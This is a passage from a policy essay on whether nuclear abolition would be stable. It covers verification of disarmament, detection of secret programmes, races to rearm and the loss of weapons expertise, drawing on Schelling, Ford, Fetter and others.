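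The inspectors found it harder to show that South Africa had never had enough uranium for a seventh bomb. The enrichment plant at Valindaba had made much less weapons uranium than its design allowed. South African officials explained that accidents had shut it down and that it had also produced reactor fuel. The inspectors worked out its probable output from the original handwritten logs, and their result agreed with South Africa's declaration to within 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA assumes a country would need for its first bomb.

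Another, less reassuring check compared the fissile uranium that entered the Valindaba plant with the amount that left it in the product, waste and depleted uranium. The two amounts should have been equal, but substantially more seemed to have gone in than come out, because the operators had kept poor records of what remained in the depleted uranium. The IAEA could have reduced the uncertainty by measuring the 370 tonnes of depleted uranium stored in some 600 cylinders at the site, but it decided that the extra confidence was not worth the expense.

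That decision was sensible because South Africa had little reason to cheat. It had no nuclear-armed enemy, and its outgoing government was worried about who would control the bombs after the move to majority rule. Russia and the United States would not accept such a gap from each other as easily, and their stockpiles are about a thousand times larger than South Africa's was.

### One bomb among thousands

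An uncertainty of one bomb would hardly matter in a treaty between countries with thousands. American officials have applied this idea to verification since 1988, when Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. James Baker, then secretary of state, added in 1992 that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations that posed no immediate danger. The two statements became known as the Nitze-Baker standard.

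Inspectors can meet this standard with fairly little effort while arsenals are large. Suppose a country hands over many warheads for dismantlement, but replaces some with dummies and keeps the real ones. By Fetter's figures, if inspectors examine 28 at random and 15 per cent are dummies, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are dummies, the chance falls to about 25 per cent. The other side can tolerate that risk while it still has thousands of warheads of its own.

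After disarmament, the 1 per cent of weapons that inspectors miss could be the only nuclear weapons in the world. Even one might then be militarily significant, and because it would already be built, detecting it would not give anyone time to respond. No inspection system can meet the Nitze-Baker standard against a well-hidden bomb.

Governments could still decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, stress that a strong verification system makes cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to be detected, which may be enough to discourage it. Missile defences or firm promises to help a victim would make a few hidden bombs less useful. Fetter concluded that disarmament would become possible when governments thought small-scale cheating unlikely or unimportant, as the United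 States, Britain and France already do of one another.

Fetter argued that trust and inspection build on each other, so the trust this requires would not make inspection unnecessary. His example was the missile treaty that Nitze defended, whose successful inspections had helped to make START I possible. That was a fair reading of events in 1996, but the missile treaty ended in 2019 and New START has now expired, so the two largest nuclear powers have since been moving away from both trust and inspection.

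### Secret plants

New production should be easier to detect than an old bomb because it needs more people and equipment, but inspectors missed a large programme in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre throughout the 1980s to count the material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared facilities, partly by an electromagnetic method that most experts considered obsolete.

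Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, with the help of defectors and American satellite photographs. They learned more in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that its 1990 crash programme was meant to use reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Muti and colleagues note that the failure led the IAEA to develop the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work.

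In 2003 the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake. They invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had revived its nuclear programme, although the IAEA had told the Security Council it had found no evidence of this. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

How easily inspectors could find a new programme depends on what the violator has to build. Reactors give off a great deal of heat, and reprocessing releases radioactive gases that instruments have detected thousands of kilometres from existing plants. Enrichment is much harder to detect, and samples might reveal a small plant only from a few kilometres away or less. But a secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and Fetter calculated that producing material for five weapons a year would require 25 to 50 tonnes of uranium concentrate. For most countries, that is more than 1 per cent of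 national output, and often more than 10 per cent. He wanted inspectors to monitor mines and mills, which safeguards did not cover at the time.

Work on the weapon itself is the hardest part of rearming to detect. American intelligence could not locate the sites where Iraq, South Africa and North Korea designed and built weapons components, though it had more success with fissile material. A former nuclear power that had kept its plutonium would therefore skip the most visible part of rearming. Muti and colleagues argue for dismantling many parts of a weapons complex at once, because the more steps a government has to reverse, the more chances inspectors have to notice, even if each step is fairly easy to reverse.

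A full programme would also employ several hundred scientists and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Bollfrass is optimistic about detection, arguing that every covert weapons programme so far has come to light, but any that stayed secret would be missing from that count. Discovery must also come early enough to allow a response, and Iraq's programme was discovered after a war fought for other reasons.

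### When a drill looks like a restart

Detection becomes harder if the treaty lets states stay ready to rebuild. These states would say they needed weapons laboratories, component workshops and perhaps a supply of tritium, the hydrogen isotope used to boost the yield of many warheads. Fetter warned that a secret programme could use all of these, and that the legal work would make the illegal work harder to spot. If every nuclear laboratory had closed, any activity at one would be evidence of a violation.

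Exercises pose the worst problem. A crew that has never practised putting a weapon together will probably do it slowly and badly, so a government that relies on rebuilding will want regular drills, as Schelling expected. In a realistic drill, as in a real restart, staff report for duty at night, trucks carry parts to the assembly hall and bombers move to new airfields. An observer might see no difference until the crew put a real pit inside real explosives, and by then the weapon would be almost ready.

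Suppose the treaty allows drills of two weeks and the crew needs three weeks to produce its first weapons. A government that disguised a restart as a drill could work for two of those three weeks before anyone could say the drill had overrun. Russia did something similar with conventional forces in February 2022, when it described its build-up in Belarus as an exercise due to end on the 20th and then invaded Ukraine on the 24th. American officials had warned that an attack was coming, but several European governments doubted them, so it took longer to agree on what the build-up meant than to detect it.

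Treaty rules could make drills easier to tell apart from a real restart. They could require crews to practise only with dummy pits, on dates announced in advance and with foreign inspectors present. The real components could stay in separate stores under international monitoring, as Fetter suggested, so that removing them would alert other governments. But these rules would make the drills less realistic and reveal the components' location to a potential attacker. A government worried about surprise attack would want to disperse the components in a crisis, when its rivals would be most alarmed to see them move.

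### Who would act

Under the NPT, the IAEA's board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council decides how to respond. This can take years. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, notes that Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz was revealed in 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Council until 2006. Most former nuclear powers could rebuild in less than four years.

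Agreement might come faster if governments trusted the people presenting the evidence. In the Vienna survey by Mayhew and colleagues, most non-nuclear states wanted the IAEA or a new international body to verify disarmament, while the nuclear-weapon states tended to prefer inspecting one another. One official from a nuclear-weapon state asked how other countries would believe the results if they had taken no part. A few governments hold the best satellite pictures and intercepted messages, and after the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, others have reason to ask for more than their word.

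Sagan thinks governments would be tougher on violators in a disarmed world. Some leaders now tolerate a new nuclear programme because they expect existing arsenals to deter its owner from using the bomb. Without those arsenals, a single violator would frighten everyone. He admits that each government would still be tempted to leave the burden of enforcement to others. He also proposes that the Security Council declare in advance that if a country withdraws from the NPT while violating it, the Council will treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace.

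Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, assumes that the major powers would not have disarmed without also setting up a stronger enforcement system, ready to respond quickly with conventional forces. Abolition may well require such a system, but the assumption does not explain how the major powers would create it. By Bollfrass's own account, the United States and others knew about the secret programmes in South Africa, Israel and Pakistan and let them continue.

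A coalition might still force a small country to stop. But if the violator were Russia, China or the United States, it could veto any Security Council action, and an attack on it would mean a major war. Russia vetoed the Council's resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, and years of Western sanctions did not make it withdraw. The other great powers would probably have to rearm, which was Schell's last resort.

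Rearming in response cannot pass the test at the start of this section if the great powers are equally prepared. The violator would keep its head start, which would grow while the others agreed on a response. If detection took two months and agreement another four, the violator would have a nuclear monopoly for six months.

The threatened states could reduce this lead by starting to rearm without waiting for others to agree. Michael O'Hanlon, in research for Brookings (2012), wanted an abolition treaty to set clear rules for when the major powers could consider rearming after a violation, which might save some of the time lost to argument. Fetter, however, wanted inspectors to have time to investigate fully, because he feared that governments would react too quickly to evidence that later proved false. If a government rearmed because of a mistake like the one over Iraq, it would be the first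 to break the treaty, and the country it had accused would have good reason to rearm too.

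## Would a race to rearm lead to war?

Once a state starts to rearm because it thinks a rival has started, each has a reason to finish first. Schelling expected the winner to use its first weapons to stop the loser from finishing. Whether it would depends on how long its lead was, how much of its rival's programme it could destroy, and how much it feared an armed rival. Arithmetic helps to show when the temptation to attack would be strong, but it cannot predict what a government would decide.

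### How far ahead the winner would be

Suppose state A secretly restarts its weapons programme, and state B starts its own when it finds out. A's lead is the time B takes to find out plus B's rebuild time, minus A's rebuild time.

Suppose A needs six months to make its first weapon and B needs eight. If B notices after two months and starts then, it finishes in ten months, so A is the only nuclear power for four months. The figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.

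| Case | A needs | B needs | B starts after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is faster and starts in secret | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| B is much faster | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | B finishes 1 month ahead |
| Both start when war breaks out | 6 months | 8 months | At once | 2 months |

Schell's argument works best in the second case, because A loses the race it started. A government that expected to lose would probably leave its programme closed, but to predict the outcome it would have to know how quickly its rival could rebuild, which the rival might well keep secret. The last case is closest to the war Schelling described. Neither side has to notice the other rearming, because each assumes that the other has started, and only the difference in speed matters.

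Politics could lengthen B's delay. David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, thought politicians would be reluctant to find a violation if it meant restarting bomb production. According to Ford, Kay gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars.

### When a lead would tempt a state to strike

Suppose B could make its weapons at any one of three sites, and A has a 0.9 probability of destroying each site it attacks. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, A destroys all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. If B has 12 such sites, the probability falls to 0.28.

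A would compare the danger of attacking with the danger of letting B catch up. Let *q* be the probability that the attack destroys every site, *L* the harm A would suffer if B survived and retaliated, and *W* the harm it expects from an armed B if it does not attack. Attacking looks better than waiting only if

*W* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

With three sites, A would be tempted to attack if it thought an armed B was more than 27 per cent as bad as nuclear retaliation, and with 12 sites the threshold rises to 72 per cent. Both figures leave out the other harms of attacking, such as a conventional war with B and the hostility of everyone else, so the real thresholds would be higher.

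Few governments in peacetime would think an armed rival that bad, as American restraint before 1949 suggests. But a government losing a major war might think that a nuclear-armed enemy would finish it off, so even a 28 per cent chance of success could look worth taking. Schelling's fear of a race during a war is therefore better founded than Kahn's fear of a preventive attack in peacetime.

A also needs more weapons if there are more sites to destroy. If it makes one bomb a month after its first, it will have only five when B completes its first weapon in the tenth month, and it will not have 12 until the seventeenth. To destroy all 12 sites during its lead, A would have to attack most of them with conventional missiles or aircraft.

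But the 12 attacks might not be independent. A single spy could reveal every location, or all the bunkers might share a weakness. Suppose A has a 50% chance of having such a spy, in which case it would destroy every site. Without the spy, it would destroy each site independently with probability 0.8. The overall probability of destroying any given site is still 0.9, but the probability of destroying all 12 rises from 0.28 to 0.53.

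Dispersal also helps only if each site can carry out the whole process on its own. Ford extends Schelling's objection to storing warheads apart from their missiles, arguing that an enemy could also attack the assembly hall or the port. If B needs 12 sites in sequence, A has to destroy only one. Even if A had only a 0.3 probability of destroying each site, it would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping B, at least until B repaired the damage.

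Drell and Jeanloz were more hopeful, because tunnelling is now cheap and effective enough for states to bury their rebuilding facilities and spread them out. Ford replied that a state would have to protect the whole system, including transport and communications, and not just parts "entombed" in separate caverns. A state could meet this objection by building several complete production lines underground, but that would be very expensive. He thought the cost might at least limit the number of countries that tried.

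Hiding the sites would be cheaper than burying them, but a state that hides them from its enemies also hides them from inspectors. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could solve the problem. A treaty might let states move components among many declared shelters, so that inspectors could count the shelters without knowing which ones held components. But a state could then hide extra components in them, unless inspectors could occasionally open them all.

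### Restraint after winning the race

Mazarr thought it "highly unlikely" that governments would adopt a doctrine of launching each weapon as soon as they had reassembled it, and concluded that a race to rebuild would not be unstable. Ford doubted this, because a doctrine does little to remove the advantage of striking before an enemy can retaliate. He also noted that many advocates of taking nuclear forces off alert argue that governments would launch on warning of an attack whatever their official policy. Those advocates cannot easily trust official policy to restrain the first country to rebuild.

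Mazarr is probably right that no government would plan to use its bombs one at a time as they were built. That would waste them and reveal how few it had. But the winner of the rearmament race Schelling describes would have several months to decide whether to use its bombs, and a president can change doctrine within hours. Mazarr's reply therefore answers concerns about accidental or automatic escalation better than concerns about a deliberate attack.

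Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied how governments control nuclear forces, instead expected countries to make some weapons ready gradually. He thought these weapons, along with others stored where no enemy could destroy them, would "provide ballast" during the rest of the race. He added that the Soviet Union had raised its nuclear alert level in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing, so a partial alert need not provoke anyone.

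Ford called this "a rather astonishing concession". If ready weapons steady a crisis, he argued, it is hard to see why states should take them off alert or abolish them. Blair could answer that a few weapons in safe places would steady a crisis with far less danger than thousands on alert. But B's weapons would restrain A only once some of them could survive an attack, and by then the period Schelling worried about would be over. The Soviet example is not reassuring for a disarmed world either, because the longer B fails to notice A's preparations, the longer A's lead will be.

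### Would states that had disarmed still behave like this?

Harald Müller, the critic of permanent virtual arsenals, replied to Schelling and Waltz in *Icons Off the Mark*, published in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2013. He accused both men of drawing confident conclusions about the future from a selective reading of the past. He also thought they contradicted themselves when comparing the risks of deterrence and disarmament, because of their faith in strategic rationality.

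The same careful leader could be cautious with nuclear weapons and strike early without them. Attacking an armed rival invites retaliation, but attacking a rival that has not finished its first bomb may leave it without one to retaliate with.

Müller (2017) made a stronger objection in *Icon off the mark*, arguing that Schelling had imagined a world without nuclear weapons but otherwise unchanged. Governments that thought a major war likely enough to need nuclear weapons would stop disarming at perhaps 50, 100 or several hundred warheads. If they did give up the last ones, they would already have settled many disputes and learned to trust one another's inspections, so the crisis in Schelling's essay would be much less likely.

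This is a good objection to using today's rivalries to predict how often disarmed states would have such crises, but it is less helpful for predicting what would happen in one. Good relations can also end. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in 1922, Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and by the end of 1941 it was at war with the other two. An abolition treaty would have to last much longer than the 1922 agreement did.

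Bollfrass based his doubts about the winner's gains on the work of Ward Wilson, a writer who argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy lost Atlanta and its capital, Richmond, but the war ended only when its armies were surrounded. Bollfrass therefore expected governments to weigh the drawbacks of rearming before they joined a race.

Wilson gives reason to doubt that a small lead would let A "rule the world", as he puts it. But A could still profit from its lead without defeating B's army if it could stop B's programme, which Schelling expected it to try to do. Japan's surrender in 1945 is also difficult to square with Wilson's argument, although historians disagree about how much the two bombs contributed to it and how much the Soviet declaration of war did.

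Two contributors to the 2009 issue of *Daedalus* that carried Schelling's essay supported abolition but took the danger of a race seriously. Sagan wrote that the possibility of rearming could make a war or deep crisis between disarmed states less stable, but could also restrain them, since each would know that the others might follow. He wanted inspection good enough that no state could start rearming unobserved, which would remove most of A's lead if B could rearm as fast. Quinlan objected that leaders might be too short-sighted for this to work. Sagan replied that foolish leaders would be more dangerous in a world with many nuclear arsenals.

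In *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009), the Norwegian disarmament specialist Sverre Lodgaard predicted the same competition in readiness as Waltz and Müller, and called it a "hedging race". He was closer to Schelling in thinking that a state that broke out would be more likely than any nuclear power today to acquire the ability to destroy its rival's forces in a first strike. He therefore wanted states to dismantle their weapons plants as well as their weapons. Schelling's analysis can thus support either keeping some weapons or removing more of the capacity to make them.

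### The mobilizations of 1914

Critics of slow-to-launch nuclear forces often compare them with the armies of 1914, and Ford extends the comparison to rebuilding. Under the plan associated with Alfred von Schlieffen, Germany meant to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing its larger but slower army. Once Russia began to mobilize, Germany lost part of its advantage every day it waited.

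Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on the 4th. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France might stay out, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army only against Russia. Moltke told him that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of so many men.

The comparison with 1914 fits virtual arsenals that crews can reassemble in days, because leaders would again have to decide before diplomats had achieved much. It fits a six-month programme less well. The German plan also required invading Belgium, with an early attack on the forts at Liège. A state can rebuild a bomb without invading anyone, and its government can stop at any stage.

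Kahn suggested that governments prepare "stop" orders for a mobilization as well as start orders. A stop order could have helped the Kaiser in 1914, but a government would hesitate to give one if it could not verify that its rival had stopped too. Historians disagree over how far the timetables caused the war, since some German leaders were willing to fight in 1914 rather than face a stronger Russia later. A war fought for that reason is closer to Kahn's preventive war than to a race that nobody wanted.

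### The ban on biological weapons

Some supporters of abolition find a more hopeful precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Many countries could make biological weapons fairly quickly, because ordinary laboratories and drug companies have the equipment and skills, but most governments have accepted a complete ban. Drell and Jeanloz, among others, suggested that a nuclear ban could likewise coexist with widespread nuclear technology.

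Ford replied that the convention has no verification or enforcement, and that some of its members have kept secret programmes. The Soviet Union's was enormous. According to Lodgaard, governments negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the Bush administration rejected it. Nuclear powers would not give up their last warheads under a treaty without verification or enforcement.

The convention is better evidence about racing than about verification. For half a century many states have been able to make biological weapons, but they have not regularly raced to do so in crises. The ability to make a weapon is not enough to start a race, because governments must also expect to gain something by winning. Biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably and may spread to the attacker's own people, whereas a nuclear weapon can destroy a rival's bomb factory within a second of arriving. The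 comparison therefore supports Bollfrass's argument only if he is right that a few nuclear weapons would be of little military use.

### Making rebuild times equal

Mazarr called unequal rebuild times perhaps the most serious problem for virtual arsenals. If both states took equally long to rebuild, state A's only lead would be the head start it gained by secrecy. It would have no lead if a war made both states start at once.

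The countries would start from very different positions. James Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin observed in a 2010 paper, which Ford cites, that Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, while the United States made its own once and then monitored and maintained them. Russia could therefore probably make many more plutonium pits a year than the United States. Mazarr also feared that dictatorships would have an advantage, because legislatures and pressure groups in democracies could delay a decision to rearm.

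Engineers could shorten the time by changing the design of the weapons. Kahn gave the example of an American tank turret that worked best when cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could cast it that way. If the army had accepted a slightly worse turret made of several pieces, it could have had it built almost anywhere. A state expecting a race might likewise choose a warhead that was heavy and inefficient but easy to assemble. It might also make the slowest parts in advance. In the 1990s, the American weapons complex stockpiled neutron generators, which help to start a warhead's chain reaction, to cover the period between closing one plant and opening its replacement.

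A treaty could ban stored components or limit the size of assembly plants, which would remove some of the largest differences in rearmament times. To make the times equal, inspectors would have to compare secret warhead designs and military procedures. Even then, unplanned delays could put one country ahead. Suppose A and B start on the same day and both plan to take six months, but each has an even chance of finishing two months late. In half of such races, one will finish two months before the other.

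### Missile defences and conventional attack

Keith Payne, an American strategist who has long supported missile defences, argued that they could protect a country's rebuilding sites. In the earlier example, A destroyed each of B's three sites with probability 0.9. If B can intercept half the incoming missiles, that probability falls to 0.45, and the chance that B loses all three sites falls from 0.73 to 0.09. Schell also saw an advantage for the defender, because a violator's small, untested force would face defences that other countries had tested and deployed openly.

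Missile defences would have the opposite effect if A had them. If A can intercept half of B's missiles, B needs four weapons to have at least a 90 per cent chance that one gets through. At one weapon a month, B would finish the fourth three months after the first, so A could feel fairly safe for seven months instead of four. Lodgaard feared that an advanced American system could give the United States a first-strike capability against other nuclear powers once arsenals were small. He favoured limits on deployment for the present, but did not rule out a shared system once states had almost no nuclear weapons left and trusted one another more.

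The race changes if the side that is behind can attack with conventional weapons. In the first example, B discovers A's programme after two months, and A has no bomb until the sixth month. For four months, B can bomb A's plants without risking nuclear retaliation. Starting a conventional war may be B's best chance of preventing A from gaining a nuclear monopoly, even if A was rearming only because it feared B. A slower programme would give B more time both to negotiate and to attack.

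The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov worried about attacks of this kind on the plants needed for rebuilding. Ford thought a treaty that equalized rebuild times might therefore also have to cover long-range conventional weapons, which would make it far harder to negotiate. Deep bunkers would protect the plants against most such attacks. But Ford noted that if only earth-penetrating nuclear weapons could reach the bunkers, a state planning to rearm would have a reason to build those weapons.

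### Accidents and extra competitors

Crews assembling weapons for the first time in years would make mistakes. Blair expected more accidents if they had no recent experience of fitting warheads to missiles or keeping forces at high readiness. The United States has made mistakes even with a permanent arsenal. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Reppy and Kelleher report that staff at the North Dakota base took 36 hours to notice the missiles were gone. An Air Force investigation traced the error partly to declining attention to nuclear work since 1991.

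Simple weapons can also be dangerous to handle. The navy officer William Parsons waited until the plane to Hiroshima had taken off before loading the bomb's explosive charge, because he feared that a crash on the runway might set off a nuclear explosion. A government in a hurry might accept similar risks. If a weapon exploded at an assembly plant during a race, the government might believe that its rival had attacked, and the explosion could destroy the evidence that it was an accident.

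A race to rearm might involve more than two states. Schell thought the nuclear balance after disarmament would be simpler than in the Cold War, but Ford expected it to be more complicated. If today's nine nuclear powers had all disarmed, there would be 36 pairs of possible rivals. Each state might prepare for several enemies rearming together, and those enemies might see its larger preparations as a threat.

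Extra competitors could also restrain the first state to rearm. If state A rearms first and attacks B, it still has to worry about C, which may finish its own bomb the next month and now has good reason to fear A. A's monopoly lasts only until a second state finishes, so it will usually be shorter when many states race. But more competitors also mean more possible misunderstandings, and more new arsenals if the race ends without a war.

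### When each side is right

Schelling's prediction is most convincing for a great-power war that has already started, between states that can rebuild nuclear weapons within months at a few sites their enemies have found. The losing side has little reason to wait, and the winning side has to fear that its enemy will get a bomb before surrendering. Equal rebuild times would make this less dangerous, but each side would still fear being second to rearm.

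His critics have the better case for a peacetime crisis between states that need years to rebuild, can quickly detect a restart and could not destroy all of each other's sites. Such a crisis would probably end before anyone had a weapon, and a government that started early would gain little. Their case is weaker for a long war. The Second World War lasted six years, so even a state that needed five years to rebuild could have finished a bomb before it ended.

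Abolition could reduce the expected number of deaths from nuclear weapons even if a race to rearm were more likely to end in nuclear use than an ordinary crisis between armed states. American and Russian leaders might now have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real, and they could use thousands of weapons. The winner of a race to rearm would have perhaps five bombs, and would have months to think. If a nuclear war between today's powers would kill fifty times as many people as a war after such a race, abolition would reduce expected deaths unless it made nuclear war at least fifty times as likely. The smaller war could grow, though, because both sides could keep producing weapons while they fought.

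This comparison also has to include conventional war. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, nearly all of them by means other than nuclear weapons. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons have prevented another war like it, abolition could cause more deaths than it prevented. Bollfrass disagrees, citing Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, whose explanation of why the superpowers never fought each other doesn't mention nuclear deterrence. No experiment can show which of them is right.

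Even without abolition, the present nuclear balance may not last. Sagan argued that if the nuclear powers refuse to disarm, more countries will eventually build weapons, and the real alternative to abolition is what the strategist Henry Rowen called "life in a nuclear armed crowd". Ford is much more sceptical about disarmament, but he also warned that nothing guarantees the present balance will continue.

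## Does losing expertise make abolition more stable?

Fifty years after abolition, nearly everyone who had ever built a nuclear weapon would be dead or long retired. Some supporters of abolition welcome this because a race to rearm is most dangerous when states can finish it within months. They think disarmed states should become less dangerous to each other as they lose the expertise to build the weapons. But states might lose it at different rates, and the state that kept the most expertise would then have a longer nuclear monopoly if it broke the treaty.

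### Longer warning and a longer lead

Suppose that when states A and B disarm, each could rebuild in 12 months. As staff retire and equipment deteriorates, A's rebuild time grows by 5 per cent a year and B's by 10 per cent. After 20 years A needs 12 × 1.05²⁰ months, or about 32, and B needs 12 × 1.10²⁰, or about 81. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast a disarmed state would lose its ability to rebuild.

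The table shows what happens if A restarts in secret and B discovers this after two months and immediately starts its own programme.

| Case | A needs | B needs | Warning before A's first weapon | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At abolition | 12 months | 12 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| After 20 years, both growing 5 per cent a year | 32 months | 32 months | 30 months | 2 months |
| After 20 years, both growing 10 per cent a year | 81 months | 81 months | 79 months | 2 months |
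| After 20 years, A growing 5 per cent and B 10 per cent | 32 months | 81 months | 30 months | 51 months |

Equal decay is good for stability because other governments have much longer to agree on what A is doing and to stop it, and A's lead is no longer than before. With unequal decay, they still have 30 months' warning, but B cannot use it to catch up. B would take 49 months longer than A to rebuild, so A would be the only nuclear power for more than four years.

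The warning matters more than the gap if A is a country that others can stop with sanctions or conventional forces, because 30 months gives them plenty of time to organise either. If A is a great power, the others may have no better response than to rearm, which B can no longer do in time.

Even if two states lose expertise at the same rate, the gap between their rebuilding times can widen if they start from different positions. If A needs six months to rebuild at abolition and B needs eight, and both times grow by 5 per cent a year, the gap grows from two months to more than five after 20 years.

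The example probably exaggerates how far the gap could widen between rich countries. A wealthy state that had forgotten everything might still need no more than four years to rebuild, the length of the Manhattan Project. If four years is the limit for both states, B reaches it after about 15 years and A after about 28. The gap peaks at about two years, when B reaches the limit, and then closes as A goes on forgetting. Uneven forgetting would then be a danger of the first few decades. A poorer country might have a higher limit, though, as China's nine-year programme suggests, so a gap between rich and poor states might never close.

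### An ageing workforce

The best evidence on how a weapons workforce shrinks comes from the United States after the Cold War. Congress asked the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission, how the weapons complex could find and keep the experts it needed without explosive testing. More than 34 per cent of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20 per cent of all American scientists and engineers. The commission expected the complex to lose people to retirement 60 to 150 per cent faster than the economy at large.

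The complex had reached this state by encouraging older workers to retire and hiring very few new ones. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes uranium components, hired 60 people for weapons work and lost more than 1,200.

Designers were a particular worry because more than 60 per cent of those at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, and a new designer needed at least five years of work alongside experienced ones. A laboratory therefore has to start training replacements well before its last designers retire, and it needs a way to tell whether the training has worked. Until 1992, laboratories could check this with a nuclear test, which showed whether a young designer's weapon performed as predicted.

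Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, described scientists trying to train successors to maintain devices without testing them. Even replacing the epoxy in an old weapon made design teams anxious. Trainees in a disarmed state would not have the old weapons to work on either.

Laboratory experts told Ford that they pass on their craft much as tradesmen teach apprentices, and that people have to do the work to learn it. One said that Los Alamos had relearned how to make pits after ten years, with great difficulty, and wondered whether it could have done so after twenty or fifty. Another, whose job was to preserve his laboratory's technical edge, could not think of any institution that had lost the lead in its field and regained it, though regaining a lead is much harder than making a bomb that works. These experts also work for laboratories that want larger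 budgets, so they have a reason to stress how easily skills disappear.

Later reports on the workforce were mixed. In 2001 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile, led by the former Livermore director John Foster, told Congress of "deep morale and personnel problems". Four years later, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, judged the contractors' recruitment and retention "generally effective". The GAO counted about 10,200 workers with critical skills in the 2003 fiscal year, of whom 37 per cent were older than 51. The workforce was still old, but the contractors had shown that they could recruit when they had money and work to offer. The complex has hired heavily again in the 2020s to modernise warheads and restart pit production. The new staff will help to replace those who retire,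 but they need years to gain experience.

A disarmed state would find recruitment harder than the United States did. Workers told the Chiles Commission that they doubted the country's long-term commitment to nuclear weapons, even though it had thousands of them and planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year maintaining them. Few ambitious young engineers would choose a career preparing to build weapons that their government had permanently renounced.

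Keeping the workforce would also be expensive. Ford cites a 1992 American study which found that the weapons complex cost hardly any less after President George H. W. Bush's arms cuts had roughly halved the rate of warhead production, because most of its costs were fixed. A disarmed government that wanted to stay ready would have to pay many of these costs indefinitely without getting any weapons. Peter Wilson, who worked on RAND's virtual abolition plan, expected that success in keeping the peace would itself make politicians lose interest.

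Governments could slow the loss of expertise. The Chiles Commission found no plan for recalling trained people who had left weapons work, even those who had only moved to another job at the same site. It proposed a small reserve of former workers with key skills, modelled partly on the military reserves, whose members are paid to train regularly and be available. A disarmed state could set up such a reserve quite cheaply, and its neighbours might not notice. A treaty that relied on the loss of expertise would have to ban these reserves.

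### Which state would forget faster?

The American figures cannot show how fast Russia or China would lose its expertise, and work on reconstitution relies mostly on American experience. Ford could draw on official studies and interviews at the American laboratories, but his main evidence for Russia is that it still remanufactures its warheads. If Russia and the United States both disarmed tomorrow, Russian production workers would probably have had more recent practice than American ones, but this does not show which country would forget faster afterwards.

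Ford suggests that a dictatorship might keep its experts by ordering them to stay, while a market economy would have to make the work attractive. That may be true for a time, but Russia struggled to keep its weapons scientists in the 1990s, when it often failed to pay them. The director of one of its two main warhead laboratories killed himself in 1996, in despair over his staff's unpaid wages. A government that neglects its experts will lose some of their skill even if it forbids them to leave.

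China has been enlarging its arsenal in the 2020s, so many of its weapons workers have presumably made warheads recently. If it disarmed soon after the expansion ended, it would have a younger and better-practised workforce than a country that had made few new weapons for decades. The date abolition takes effect could therefore favour one state over another, even if the treaty treats them identically.

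A government may not know how much its workforce has forgotten. American officials didn't discover that they could no longer make Fogbank until they needed more of it. In the example above, B's leaders might still believe after 20 years that they could rebuild in 12 months. If A's leaders believed it too, that belief might deter them from cheating even though B could no longer rebuild that quickly. But B might take risks in a crisis that it would have avoided if it had known how long rebuilding would take.

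### Disarmament by forgetting

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that after a long break, a state would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons. If they are right, supporters of abolition have a way past one of the main political obstacles. Governments could disarm now because they believed they could rebuild, and that ability would then gradually disappear without anyone having to negotiate it away.

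Ford reports that some advocates like the idea of reconstitution for this reason, and calls it "stealth disarmament". The nuclear powers would disarm themselves by accident and realize it only afterwards.

Letting expertise fade makes abolition more stable only while governments do not look closely at what they have lost. A state that depended on rebuilding for its security would presumably run drills, and a failed drill would reveal that its skills had declined. The government might then spend heavily to recover them, as the United States did when it became alarmed about its own nuclear weapons complex. Rivals that saw sudden hiring at the old laboratories could mistake this recovery for a decision to rebuild weapons. Losing expertise is safer when states have openly agreed to it, because each then has less reason to be shocked by the loss or to hide an attempt to reverse it.

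Ford's main objection is that states would lose expertise at different rates. A country that kept its skills longer could end up with a monopoly, even if nobody had planned it. How likely this is depends on how quickly each state would lose its skills, which nobody knows.

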